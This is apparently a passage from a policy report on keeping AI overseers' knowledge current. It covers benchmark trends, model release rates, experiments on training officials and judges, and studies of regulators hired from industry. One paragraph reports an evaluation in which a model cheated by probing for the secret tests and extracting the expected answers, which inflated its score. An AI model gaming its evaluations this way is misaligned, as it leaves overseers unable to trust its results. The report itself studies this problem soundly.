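Results from real workplaces are less impressive. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the group's standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the horizons that benchmarks imply with figures OpenAI and Google released on their internal AI use. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.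 Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

The size of that gap is uncertain because Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolated from Epoch AI's capability index, not measured by METR. But its direction is believable, since METR finds that agents do much worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result. An overseer concerned with jobs should therefore probably discount the benchmark trend heavily, but one concerned with hacking should discount it less, because a break-in either works or it doesn't, and an attacker can try again.

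The pace could also increase, and outsiders may find it hard to tell. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's recent estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR's published study was heavily redacted, and Naam complains that Anthropic had METR remove the most compelling evidence.

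### How often new models appear

OpenAI released nine numbered GPT versions in about 15 months, or roughly one every two months. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and GPT-6.2 in November 2026, with 5.1 through 5.6 and 6 in between. This count excludes sister models and the canceled GPT-6.1 Astra.

Between April 2025 and early May 2026, METR added 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to its log, on 12 different dates. The median gap between those dates was 30 days. The companies' own releases were probably closer together, because the log leaves out models that METR never measured and uses the dates when METR published its measurements, which can be well after a launch. Even at the logged rate, a board that meets four times a year would usually have two or three new sets of results to consider at each meeting.

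### Which changes make knowledge stale

Most new versions of an AI system make little of what an overseer knows obsolete. Someone who could follow the safety report for GPT-6 Astra can follow the one for GPT-6.2. The overseer still has to read the new report, because the scores are different and the safeguards may be too, but that takes days of work and no new training.

A higher score matters more when it reaches the limit of what the test can measure. A board member who learned in January 2026 what a METR time horizon meant could still use that knowledge in March, but needed to know that the figure for the newest model might be several times too high or too low. By late November, the figure came from different tasks. The concept of a time horizon was still in use, but the figures and the confidence they deserved had changed within the year.

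New behavior can do more damage because it can change what a test result means. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests were. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on which cheating attempts it caught and how it counted them. Before models cheated this much, an overseer could reasonably treat a high score as evidence of ability and worry mainly about low scores. Now the overseer has to check high scores too, and ask how many successes the testers threw out and why.

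New ways of building models appear less often than any of these changes, but they can undermine knowledge that officials have already written into law. The clearest case is the training compute thresholds in the US executive order of October 2023 and the EU's AI Act. They were sensible at the time because bigger training runs had reliably produced better models, and a company could estimate the compute before the model was finished. On 12 September 2024, six weeks after the AI Act came into force, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Computing used after training, which the thresholds leave out, then began to matter much more.

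The thresholds can miss large increases in the computation a model uses to answer, as a rough calculation shows. Engineers usually estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Producing an answer takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a short reply of 500 tokens takes about 10¹⁴. If the model reasons for 100,000 tokens first, it uses about 200 times as much computation, and if it makes 100 such attempts and keeps the best, about 20,000 times as much. It may solve far harder problems that way, but its training total doesn't change, so it stays below the threshold.

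The threshold is still useful. The training that teaches a model to reason counts toward the total, and a model far above the threshold is still likely to be among the more capable ones. The AI Act's drafters also expected the number to become outdated. The European Commission can change it without a new law, and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk if the model is capable enough. But to use that second power, the AI Office needs people who can tell which of the many models below the threshold are capable enough. A fixed number was attractive partly because it seemed to make that judgment unnecessary.

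## Experiments on teaching officials and legislators

Officials need judgment to spot a dangerous model below a compute threshold, and most have to acquire it on the job. Researchers have tested what a few hours or days of teaching can achieve, usually by randomly assigning officials to a course and later comparing them with officials who got a different course or none. Most of the courses covered economics or social programs, which change much more slowly than AI, but a few covered AI.

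### Statistics for new civil servants

*Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) tested a course on telling causation from correlation. The students, described in the study as deputy ministers, were about 200 new recruits to Pakistan's elite civil service, which accepts about 200 of the 15,000 people who take its entrance exam each year.

Each recruit chose between an undergraduate-level statistics book and a self-help book, and a lottery weighted by that choice determined which one they got. They had a month to write two 1,500-word essays, one summarizing the book and one applying it to their work. Four months after the assignment began, they joined an online session with a half-hour video lecture by one of the book's authors, presentations by the best essayists and a half-hour discussion. The self-help group did the same with its own book, so any difference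 between the groups should come from the statistics.

About six months after the books went out, the researchers asked the recruits to choose between deworming schoolchildren and building school computer labs in a small city. Officials of similar rank faced that choice at the time. The researchers recommended the computer labs, so that nobody would pick deworming to please them. The recruits then read a short summary of a randomized study that found deworming raised hourly earnings by 13% up to 20 years later. Among those who had studied statistics, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The change came from people who had expected a smaller benefit than the study found, which suggests that they were using the figure. According to Mehmood and colleagues' 2023 slides on the experiment, the course had no effect on support for policies that lacked randomized evidence.

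The recruits who changed their choice didn't necessarily make a better one. The summary contained no evidence about computer labs, and a careful official might have asked for some before switching. The course clearly made the recruits respond to the kind of evidence it had taught them to trust, but that is only part of good judgment.

Their exam results are better evidence of learning. Four to six months after the training, the recruits' academy tested them at the end of its own eight-week courses on research methods and public policy. Those who had studied the statistics book scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher, enough to put an average recruit ahead of roughly 70% to 80% of the comparison group. Presumably they found the courses easier because they already knew some of the material, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity predicts.

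These students were unusually motivated, though. They had just passed a very competitive exam, the essays counted toward graduation, and their results at the academy affected where the government would post them. A company director or a senior legislator has much less reason to finish a textbook.

### Forty-five minutes for mayors

A single short session can also have a lasting effect if it recommends something easy to do. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 Brazilian mayors who were going to a national convention. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter explained what the letters contain and described randomized studies in which the letters had increased payments.

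Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended the session. When the researchers surveyed municipal officials 15 to 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities in the control group were using such letters. Attending the session had raised the probability by 10 percentage points. Being invited had raised it by only about 4 points, since most invited mayors did not attend. The smaller figure is more useful for anyone planning to offer optional briefings to busy people.

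The mayors may have responded to something other than the research, since some may have simply learned that the letters existed or come away thinking more about unpaid taxes. They also needed very little skill to act on what they heard, because the policy was cheap and they received template letters to copy, as Vivalt and Coville (2023) mention in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*. An AI overseer could probably learn in 45 minutes to ask what test score would have counted as a failure. Learning to judge the answer is harder, and the experiment provides little evidence about that.

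Hjort and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, to see how research changes beliefs. The officials were willing to give up about $36 worth of lottery tickets, on average, to learn what a study of early childhood programs had found. Most then moved their estimates toward the result, but about a quarter didn't change them. The experiment measured beliefs only minutes after the officials learned the result.

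### How officials weigh uncertain results

Safety tests often give uncertain results, so overseers need to know how far to trust those results. Vivalt and Coville studied this at workshops that the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank ran for officials, aid staff and researchers. Participants first estimated how likely various effects of a development program were. They then saw study results in which the experimenters had randomly varied the effect size and the confidence interval, the range that shows how precise an estimate is.

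Vivalt and Coville compared the answers with a standard rule for combining old beliefs with new evidence:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = variance of old belief / (variance of old belief + variance of study result)

Variance measures uncertainty here, so k is smaller when the study is less precise. Suppose an official expects a program to raise school enrollment by 2 points, and a study finds 6. If the official's belief and the study are equally uncertain, k is one half and the official's estimate should move to 4. If the study's variance is three times the belief's, k is one quarter and the estimate should move only to 3.

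Participants didn't distinguish enough between precise and imprecise studies, and they changed their views more after good news than after bad. Together, these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than someone following the rule would, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow. The government officials started out more certain than the researchers, despite knowing less about the programs, but Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between the groups. The sample was small because fewer than a third of eligible attendees finished the survey during workshop breaks.

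The same biases would matter in AI oversight, although nobody in this experiment was judging AI. METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 had a very wide range, and an official who ignored the range would be far too confident in the figure. A bias toward good news could also make a passed safety test seem more reassuring than it is.

Participants responded more sensibly when they saw the number of people in a study instead of the equivalent confidence interval. Stating how few long tasks the METR figure is based on might therefore help. Vivalt and Coville also list decision aids, which Toma and Bell tested in 2023, among the methods that have had some success helping officials respond to evidence.

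Officials seem to understand the value of a large study without being taught. The Brazilian officials gave larger studies more weight, and Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials preferred them too. But the American officials had no preference between experiments and observational studies, even though observational studies are much worse at separating causes from correlations. A course like the Pakistani one might teach them the difference.

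Officials may still care more about who recommends something than about what a study found. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked policymakers to choose between hypothetical programs. They would accept a program that raised enrollment by 5.4 percentage points less if a local expert recommended it, a difference larger than the entire effect of most programs. If officials who oversee AI think the same way, their choice of adviser could easily matter more than how well they read a safety report.

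### Emails about AI to American legislators

Legislators have to pay attention to AI before they can learn about it. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff tested what gets their attention. Working with an AI think tank, they ran a preregistered experiment in which they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices got a story, some got expert information, and some got only background on the organization. The stories included one about growing competition between the United States and China and one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

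The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a webinar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the emails that only described the organization, according to the researchers' article republished by The Living Library. Expert information did about as well as stories. Messages about economic competition and about ethical harm were equally engaging, whichever party the legislator belonged to, according to the researchers' LSE article, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024).

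The experiment measured engagement rather than understanding. Someone could have clicked on a fact sheet and closed it ten seconds later, or attended a webinar without learning from it. The person who clicked may also have been an aide. The 30% increase is relative, so most offices could have ignored every version of the email.

Still, attention is scarce in a legislature, and this result suggests that expertise gives a sender no special advantage in getting it. An AI company with a good story about curing disease, or a campaigner with a frightening one, could do as well as a scientist with data. Such stories can be useful. An office that reads about a real failure, such as the arrest of Robert Williams, may go on to ask how often such mistakes happen, though somebody there must then be able to judge the answer.

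### What officials pick up from their teachers

In the experiment closest to teaching officials about AI, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024, *AI Education as State Capacity*) randomly assigned senior Pakistani officials to workshops on AI. The workshops made officials more willing to adopt AI and increased the funding they allocated to digitization. Citizens also rated their efforts more highly, particularly on land disputes. Separately exposing some officials to activism about AI fairness reduced their willingness to adopt AI, their funding for digitization and their ratings from citizens.

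The officials' budgets rose or fell depending on whether they had heard about the good or bad side of AI. Neither change shows that they had become better at telling good AI projects from bad ones, which is what overseers need to do. A course can apparently make officials more enthusiastic or more wary without improving their judgment much.

*Training Policymakers in AI* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021) is a registered plan for what was probably the same experiment. Over two days in November 2021, 100 officials would attend a workshop on AI's benefits, 100 would attend one on its harms, and 100 would attend neither. If those were the workshops, they took place a year before ChatGPT came out, and what the officials learned about the limits of AI soon needed revising.

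American judges provide evidence over a much longer period. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) studied the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, whose intensive course trained almost half of all federal judges between 1976 and 1999. Judges were not assigned to the course at random, but it was popular with judges of all backgrounds, and when it had more applicants than places, as it often did, places went to whoever applied first. The researchers could therefore compare each judge's decisions before and after the course, using published appeals court opinions and a million criminal sentences.

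Ash and colleagues found that after the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions, gave more conservative rulings in economic cases, ruled against regulatory agencies more often, favored weaker antitrust enforcement and imposed longer criminal sentences. The course came out of the law-and-economics movement, and the judges seem to have absorbed some of the movement's outlook along with its methods. The results held when the researchers controlled for factors that predicted when judges attended, a check they needed because judges who were already becoming more conservative might have been keener to apply.

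The effects also seem to have lasted. In a 2017 draft, Ash and colleagues reported that judges who had taken the course gave sentences about 20% longer, or ten extra months, after the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom over sentencing. That ruling came in 2005, at least five years after the last course in the study. Learning that lasts this long is valuable if what was taught stays true, but in a field like AI, it could leave an official confident in ideas that specialists have dropped.

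Courses can also target officials' values. In *Altruism in governance*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024) had junior ministers in Pakistan study the usefulness of empathy, which raised the ministers' altruism by at least 0.4 standard deviations. It therefore matters who teaches the officials who oversee AI. A company that trains its own regulator could shape what the regulator thinks is reasonable without telling it anything false.

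Shorter courses don't always have such clear effects. In December 2025, Kayani and Shah taught about 180 Pakistani judges four hours of economics over two days (*Strengthening Judicial Independence*, 2026). A randomly chosen half took a test of rational decision-making before the lessons, and the rest took it afterward. The lessons had a statistically significant effect in at least one of the models, which is weak evidence that they worked. The researchers didn't test any judges months later to see whether the effect lasted.

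### Judges who practiced with an AI tool

Officials may learn more about AI by practicing on their own work than from general lectures. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, tested this on 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judiciary. Most of them got access to JudgeGPT and a course on using it. JudgeGPT was a chatbot that combined OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a library of Pakistani laws and rulings. The course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, plus practical assignments. It warned the judges that the chatbot could invent citations and taught them to check its sources.

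Another 180 judges got the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, which covered machine learning and the biases of AI. A control group of 182 took the same course without the chatbot. Before the experiment, about a quarter of the judges were familiar with any large language model.

Forty weeks later, judges who had taken the JudgeGPT course had sent the chatbot more than 200 messages each on average, compared with fewer than 50 for those given the chatbot and the general course. The JudgeGPT course also led judges to ask the chatbot more often to summarize or improve text, and less often to answer open-ended legal questions, which the course had warned were especially likely to produce made-up answers. Officials can evidently learn where an AI system is unreliable from about nine hours of lectures, and change how they work as a result.

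The study did not test what the judges knew about AI, and using a tool sensibly is different from deciding whether a company may sell it. Its most striking result was an estimated 6.3% rise in resolved cases in a court where about 20% of judges had taken the JudgeGPT course. If those judges alone were responsible, each must have resolved roughly 30% more cases. That is a large increase for a chatbot they opened about one and a half times a week, so the true effect may well be smaller.

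Judges who practiced with a chatbot on their own kind of work during a course used it much more than judges whose course covered machine learning in general. By analogy, an oversight board might learn more from working through last year's safety report with a specialist than from a lecture on neural networks.

Some organizations now train many officials in AI, but their own accounts are weaker evidence than a controlled trial. Apolitical's *Gov AI Campus in Action* (2025) describes a program that aims to prepare a million public servants. Rwandan members of parliament took a course in 2025, according to Cenfri's *Members of Rwandan Parliament receive training on AI* (2025). Qhala Trust's *Implementing AI Literacy Programs for Policymakers* draws lessons from classes of 30 to 60 people in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, based mainly on trainers' observations and participants' feedback. Trainers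 can learn from such feedback which sessions people found helpful, but they would have to give participants a safety report with a missing danger threshold to find out whether they can now spot the omission.

### Teaching a subject that keeps changing

Days of teaching, and sometimes less, can change what officials decide months later. But the experiments with the longest follow-up taught lessons that were still true when researchers checked back. These lessons covered the effect of reminder letters, which changes little from year to year, and the fact that correlation doesn't prove causation.

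The table shows how much AI would have changed over the same periods, using METR's estimate that time horizons double every 131 days.

| Course | Teaching | Latest follow-up | Growth in AI time horizons over that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics for Pakistani recruits | One book, two essays, one online session | About 6 months | 2.6-fold |
| JudgeGPT for Pakistani judges | Nine hours of lectures, plus assignments | 40 weeks | 4.4-fold |
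| Tax letters for Brazilian mayors | 45 minutes | 15–24 months | 11- to 48-fold |

None of these experiments tested whether officials' judgment keeps up when the subject changes. A mayor who remembered the session on tax letters could still act on it two years later, but a two-year-old figure for AI time horizons would be too out of date to rely on.

To test this, researchers could teach a randomly chosen group of officials to read AI safety reports, wait six months, and then give everyone a report on a newer model in which an old sign of quality has become misleading. For example, the model might have earned a high score partly by cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. The researchers would check whether the trained officials asked how many successes the testers had thrown out, and whether a short refresher made them more likely to ask. They could also repeat the exercise every few months with new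 reports to estimate how quickly an overseer's knowledge of AI goes out of date, which so far is a guess.

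## Statistical studies of expert hiring, secondments and staff turnover

An oversight body that cannot wait for its officials to learn about AI can hire people who already understand it. Someone who tested models at an AI company last month brings knowledge that a two-day course could not provide. But they may also trust former colleagues too readily, or hope to return to the industry for a higher salary. Toynbee, in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, describes this as a trade-off between expertise and the risk of favoring past or future employers.

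Most of the statistical evidence is about American bank regulators, securities lawyers and patent examiners. The AI bodies set up since 2023 also hire from AI companies, but they are too new and too small for statistical studies.

### Two theories of the revolving door

The "revolving door" is the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it regulates. Economists have two main theories about how the prospect of an industry job affects officials. The capture theory is that officials go easy on likely employers in the hope of being hired. The schooling theory is that companies hire former regulators for their skill and their knowledge of the rules, so ambitious officials learn as much as they can and show their knowledge by being strict.

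| What researchers can observe | Capture predicts | Schooling predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who later join industry | More lenient than those who stay | Stricter than those who stay |
| Departures when enforcement is tough | Fewer | More |
| A company that hires a former regulator | Lighter treatment by the agency | Better compliance or lower risk |

Both can be true in one agency, since an official may be strict in general and lenient toward one favorite firm.

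If the schooling theory is right, even officials who care only about pay, the "slackers" of Gailmard and Patty's model, have a reason to become experts. But they also have a reason to prefer complicated rules, because knowing those rules makes them more valuable to a future employer.

### Bank regulators and securities lawyers

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used 34,064 online résumés of people who had worked for American bank regulators to track their job changes from 1988 to 2013. They measured how tough regulators were by counting severe penalties, such as cease-and-desist orders, in each state and year. When penalties were more frequent, many more people joined the regulators and slightly more left for the private sector. The capture theory predicts fewer departures at such times, so the result fits the schooling theory better.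 But totals like these can't show whether a particular examiner did a favor for a particular bank, and Lucca and colleagues call the test "admittedly naïve."

In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced the careers of 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The lawyers worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007, and about 31% of them later joined private law firms. The researchers judged how aggressive each lawyer had been by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

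SEC lawyers who later joined private firms won larger damages in cases that involved damages, but otherwise did about as well as their colleagues. The results were clearest for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Lawyers whose new firms were at the 75th percentile for this work, rather than the median, had won 28% higher damages, and the likelihoods of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive were each about 7% higher in their cases. These firms apparently wanted lawyers who had been tough opponents. On a few measures, though, enforcement was weaker among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

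deHaan and colleagues could see only cases that the SEC had already filed. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer might have dropped a case before anyone outside the agency heard of it. They looked separately at cases with heavy press coverage, where quietly dropping the charges would have been difficult, and found no sign of leniency there either. That is some reassurance, but an AI regulator makes many of its most important choices before there is any case, for example when it accepts a company's promise to fix a problem.

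Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied financial firms that hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. In the quarter after such a hire, the firm-specific part of share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average level. Firms also borrowed less. Nothing similar happened when a firm hired an executive with no regulatory experience, or one from an agency that did not regulate it. Shive and Forster found little evidence of lighter enforcement in the two years before or after the hire, though they could see only public penalties. Many firms seem to have wanted help managing risk. That help is good for the firms and perhaps for their customers, but the regulator loses the former employee's expertise.

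### Favors from patent examiners

Zheng notes in *The revolving door* that a growing number of studies find either no clear capture or the opposite. Patent examiners are an exception, and their work resembles AI oversight more than a securities trial does. An examiner has a degree in the relevant technology, studies claims about an invention that the applicant knows far better, and has limited time to decide.

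Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied about 1.02 million decisions by examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Many examiners leave to join the law firms that file applications for inventors. Tabakovic and Wollmann matched examiners to the firms that later hired them and compared how each examiner treated different firms. The office assigns applications within each specialized unit more or less at random, so examiners could not simply pick easy cases from firms they liked.

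Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. This result seems to depend on very few cases, because excluding applications from an examiner's future employer shrank the sample by fewer than 200 applications. Their other tests therefore matter a great deal. Examiners were also about 5 percentage points more generous to other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, where they might equally have found work. Favoritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring, and examiners who later left were more lenient toward firms near their old universities. Patents that went to an examiner's future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests that they were weaker. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for all these findings.

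One plausible reason that patent examiners go easy on future employers, when SEC lawyers did not, is that few people see an examiner's decisions. An SEC lawyer who wins a big case impresses every law firm in the field. A patent examiner's name appears on the letter to the applicant's law firm, but few other people notice the decision. A supervisor must approve it, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a "rubber stamp," because supervisors are busy and have incentives to keep output high. An examiner can therefore please a possible employer by being lenient, with little risk.

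On this reading, publishing an evaluation of an AI model gives the evaluator a reason to be thorough, while private talks with the developer leave more room for favors. The EU's AI Office prefers to start with technical talks, so it would have good reason to make sure a second specialist really checks what the first one accepts.

### Patent examiners and time

Time pressure probably affects patents more than favoritism does. The patent office gives examiners less time per application each time they move up a pay grade, typically by 10% to 15%, so examiners at the top grade get about half as long as those at the bottom. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) tracked how individual examiners' decisions changed through these promotions. The data covered 1.4 million applications, according to IPWatchdog's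 *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019).

Frakes and Wasserman found that grant rates rose by 9 to 19 percentage points as examiners' time allowance halved, even after controlling for years of experience. They estimate that if every examiner had as many hours as the most junior ones, the office's overall grant rate would fall by roughly 14 points. Favoritism toward a future employer changed grant rates by a similar amount, but it affected only a tiny share of applications, whereas time pressure affected most of them.

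Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat had earlier found that more experienced examiners grant more patents, as Written Description (2014) recounts. That finding alone could mean that experience makes examiners careless or that it teaches them to recognize a good invention. Frakes and Wasserman's comparison suggests that part of the difference comes from the shrinking time allowance.

When the patent office halves the hours, it in effect assumes that a senior examiner can do the same work twice as fast as a junior one. If that were true, an examiner's grant rate would stay about the same after a promotion. The rate rises, which suggests that experience speeds examiners up by less than the office assumes. This conclusion holds only if the extra patents are mistakes. Junior examiners might instead be rejecting too many good applications, but Frakes and Wasserman argue that the extra patents are of low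 quality.

AI overseers may also be tempted to rely on experience to offset a growing workload. If the number of models doubles and the team stays the same size, each model gets half as much attention. An expert from a leading AI company may notice a weak test faster than a career official would, but still needs time to read the results and ask for more.

### Favoritism toward past employers

The first concern when an overseer hires from industry is that a recruit's last job may create a conflict of interest. In *Conflicted Regulators*, Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024) studied more than 250 SEC accountants and over 19,000 reviews of companies' financial statements. Most of the accountants had come from one of the four big accounting firms, which audit most public companies. The researchers examined what happened when an accountant reviewed a company audited by the accountant's former firm.

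The researchers focused on statements known to contain an error because the company later had to correct it. *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that review teams with no such connection caught the error 32% of the time, compared with 16% to 19% for connected teams. The 2024 draft put the difference at about 30%, so its exact size is uncertain. Connected reviewers asked fewer questions and pushed back less when companies answered. They had nothing obvious to gain, and Toynbee suspects they were unaware of what they were doing.

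deHaan and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not. Their test was small, with 195 pairings of a lawyer and a case, and it compared the lawyers' cases in general. It could easily have missed a soft spot for one former employer.

The accounting study suggests that an agency can limit conflicts of interest by assigning people away from their old firm's clients, and still keep most of the benefit of hiring from industry. A former Deloitte accountant, for example, can use their knowledge of audits on a company that KPMG audits. The SEC seems to do this at first. Reviewers had only a 3% chance of being assigned a connected company in their first year, but 25% in their second.

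Keeping experts out of reviews of their former employers is harder in AI, where only a handful of companies build frontier models. A small team might have only one person who understands a certain kind of test, and that person may have learned it at the company whose model is under review. Without them, nobody on the team can run the test properly.

Waiting for the bias to fade is also less attractive in AI. At the SEC, the bias was strongest in a recruit's first three to five years. Accounting knowledge is still useful after five years, but if knowledge of AI had a half-life of one year, only an eighth of a recruit's initial knowledge would still hold after three years, and about 3% after five. An AI overseer would do better to use new recruits immediately and have someone from a different background check their work.

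### Limits on later jobs

Governments usually try to prevent favors to future employers with a cooling-off period. In the United States, senior federal officials may not contact their former agency on behalf of someone else for a year after they leave, though they can still advise a new employer behind the scenes. The rule applies to officials whose base pay reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021).

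*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) used that threshold to detect officials who wanted to keep their job options open. It drew on about 22 million federal payroll records from 2004 to 2021, one per employee per year. In 33 agencies, unusually many people earned just under the threshold. The researchers estimate that about half of those who would otherwise have earned slightly more kept their pay down, apparently by passing up promotions and raises, at a cost of about $6,400 a year. An earlier version, summarized in Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), found 13 such agencies and put the share at about a third, so the estimates depend heavily on the method.

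The best evidence that the rule caused this behavior comes from the SEC, whose staff were exempt until 2014. Their salaries began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues then compared SEC enforcement lawyers just above and just below the threshold, in a sample of 609 from 2010 to 2017. The new restriction made outside jobs less valuable only to those above it, and they became more active enforcers than those below, which is consistent with capture. But the share of lawyers below the threshold rose from 64% to 94%, so the comparison rests on the few who stayed above it. Those few may have been unusually committed to government work and likely to become tougher even without the restriction.

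This study does not necessarily contradict the one by deHaan and colleagues, because a lawyer who wants a private job might bring fewer cases but fight harder in those that reach court. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that senior officials who had moved between government and business enforced rules more strictly than their peers. These officials also handled more rules, and more complex ones, so the kind of job they held may explain some of the difference.

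Using a simulation, Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that doubling the restriction to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of staff by 0.13%, while abolishing it would raise leniency by 1.7% and recruitment by 0.2%. The effects are small partly because officials can avoid the rule by staying below the threshold. Wirsching found in *Sorting for K Street* that congressional staff avoid a similar rule in the same way.

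These estimates cover federal employees in general, few of whom could earn several times as much by leaving. An AI specialist with that option might turn down the government job because of a two-year ban. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that restrictions should depend on the agency and the new job. In AI, it would make sense to place tighter restrictions on moving to a company whose model the official has just reviewed than on moving to a university.

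### How long experts stay

An agency that hires quickly gains little if its recruits soon leave. Lucca and colleagues fitted a trend to bank regulators' résumés and estimated that about 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with about 64% of those who started in 2008. Regulators with a master's degree, law degree or doctorate stayed about two years less than others, a large difference given a median stay of six years.

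The decline may be smaller than it looks. People often leave short, old jobs off their résumés, so some who spent a year at a regulator in the late 1980s are probably missing. The sample also includes people who worked at these agencies but never examined a bank.

Taken at face value, the two figures imply that the share of new recruits who left each year rose from about 4% to about 14%. In the earlier model of an overseer's knowledge, that increase would reduce total knowledge by 37% if knowledge had a half-life of five years, but by 13% if the half-life were one year. Both reductions depend on the regulator continuing to find up-to-date replacements.

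Bank regulators find replacements most easily during recessions, when more people moved from private jobs into regulation. More people moved the other way during booms. AI oversight bodies have to recruit during an AI boom, when companies are competing for the same people.

Higher pay should help, but its form matters. A study by Jason Chen, Jakub Hajda and Joseph Kalmenovitz, described on ProMarket's *Joseph Kalmenovitz* page, found that paying regulators for performance made them work harder but also led them, especially the most productive, to leave for private jobs. A good performance record may help a regulator find other work.

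### Secondments

In a secondment, an agency borrows a specialist from another organization for a fixed period. This avoids part of the retention problem because everyone knows from the start that the expert will leave. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits, but not from ordinary companies. An assignment can last up to two years and be extended to four. The agency and the home employer negotiate who pays.

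Federal conflict-of-interest law generally bars visiting experts from matters that affect their home employer's finances, so an agency can lose much of the help it wanted. The US government's AI testing centre lost Paul Christiano's help with evaluations in much the same way, although he was not a secondee.

A secondee from an AI company would raise both worries about the revolving door, because they might favor the company as their past employer and as their next one. The whole secondment would also fall within the years after leaving a firm when SEC accountants were most likely to miss errors by that firm's clients. University researchers are usually a safer choice, though many have funding from AI companies or hope to work for one.

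The right length for a secondment depends on how quickly the visitor becomes useful and how quickly the visitor's knowledge goes out of date. Suppose a visitor needs s years to learn how the agency works and contributes nothing until then. The visitor's knowledge has a half-life of h years, and the agency replaces each visitor after T years with someone fully up to date. The average usefulness of the post is then

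U = h × (2^(−s/h) − 2^(−T/h)) / (0.693 × T)

where 1 would mean a person who is always useful and always current. The table assumes that settling in takes six months.

| Length of secondment | Five-year half-life | One-year half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 18 months | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 2 years | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 3 years | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| 4 years | 0.65 | 0.23 |

If a secondee's knowledge lasts, the best length for a secondment is about three years. If it goes out of date quickly, the best length falls to about 18 months, and keeping the same person for four years loses about a third of the value. The standard two-year American assignment works reasonably well in both cases. The calculation undervalues long stays, because a secondee who tests new models every month keeps learning. It also leaves out what the secondee teaches colleagues.

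An agency's permanent staff largely determine what it keeps after a visiting expert leaves. The visitor can leave behind test software, written methods and a list of questions that developers answered badly, but someone on the staff must understand these well enough to update them for the next model. American law requires a federal employee who goes on assignment outside the federal government to return for at least as long as the assignment lasted, but an outside expert who comes to an agency can leave without any further contact.

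The evidence on whether secondments improve decisions is only descriptive. An agency can count its secondees and list their projects, but nobody seems to have compared its decisions with those it would have made without them. This is also true of British regulators that borrow staff from industry, such as the Takeover Panel, which oversees company takeovers and uses secondees from law firms and banks.

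### Speed of learning and bias

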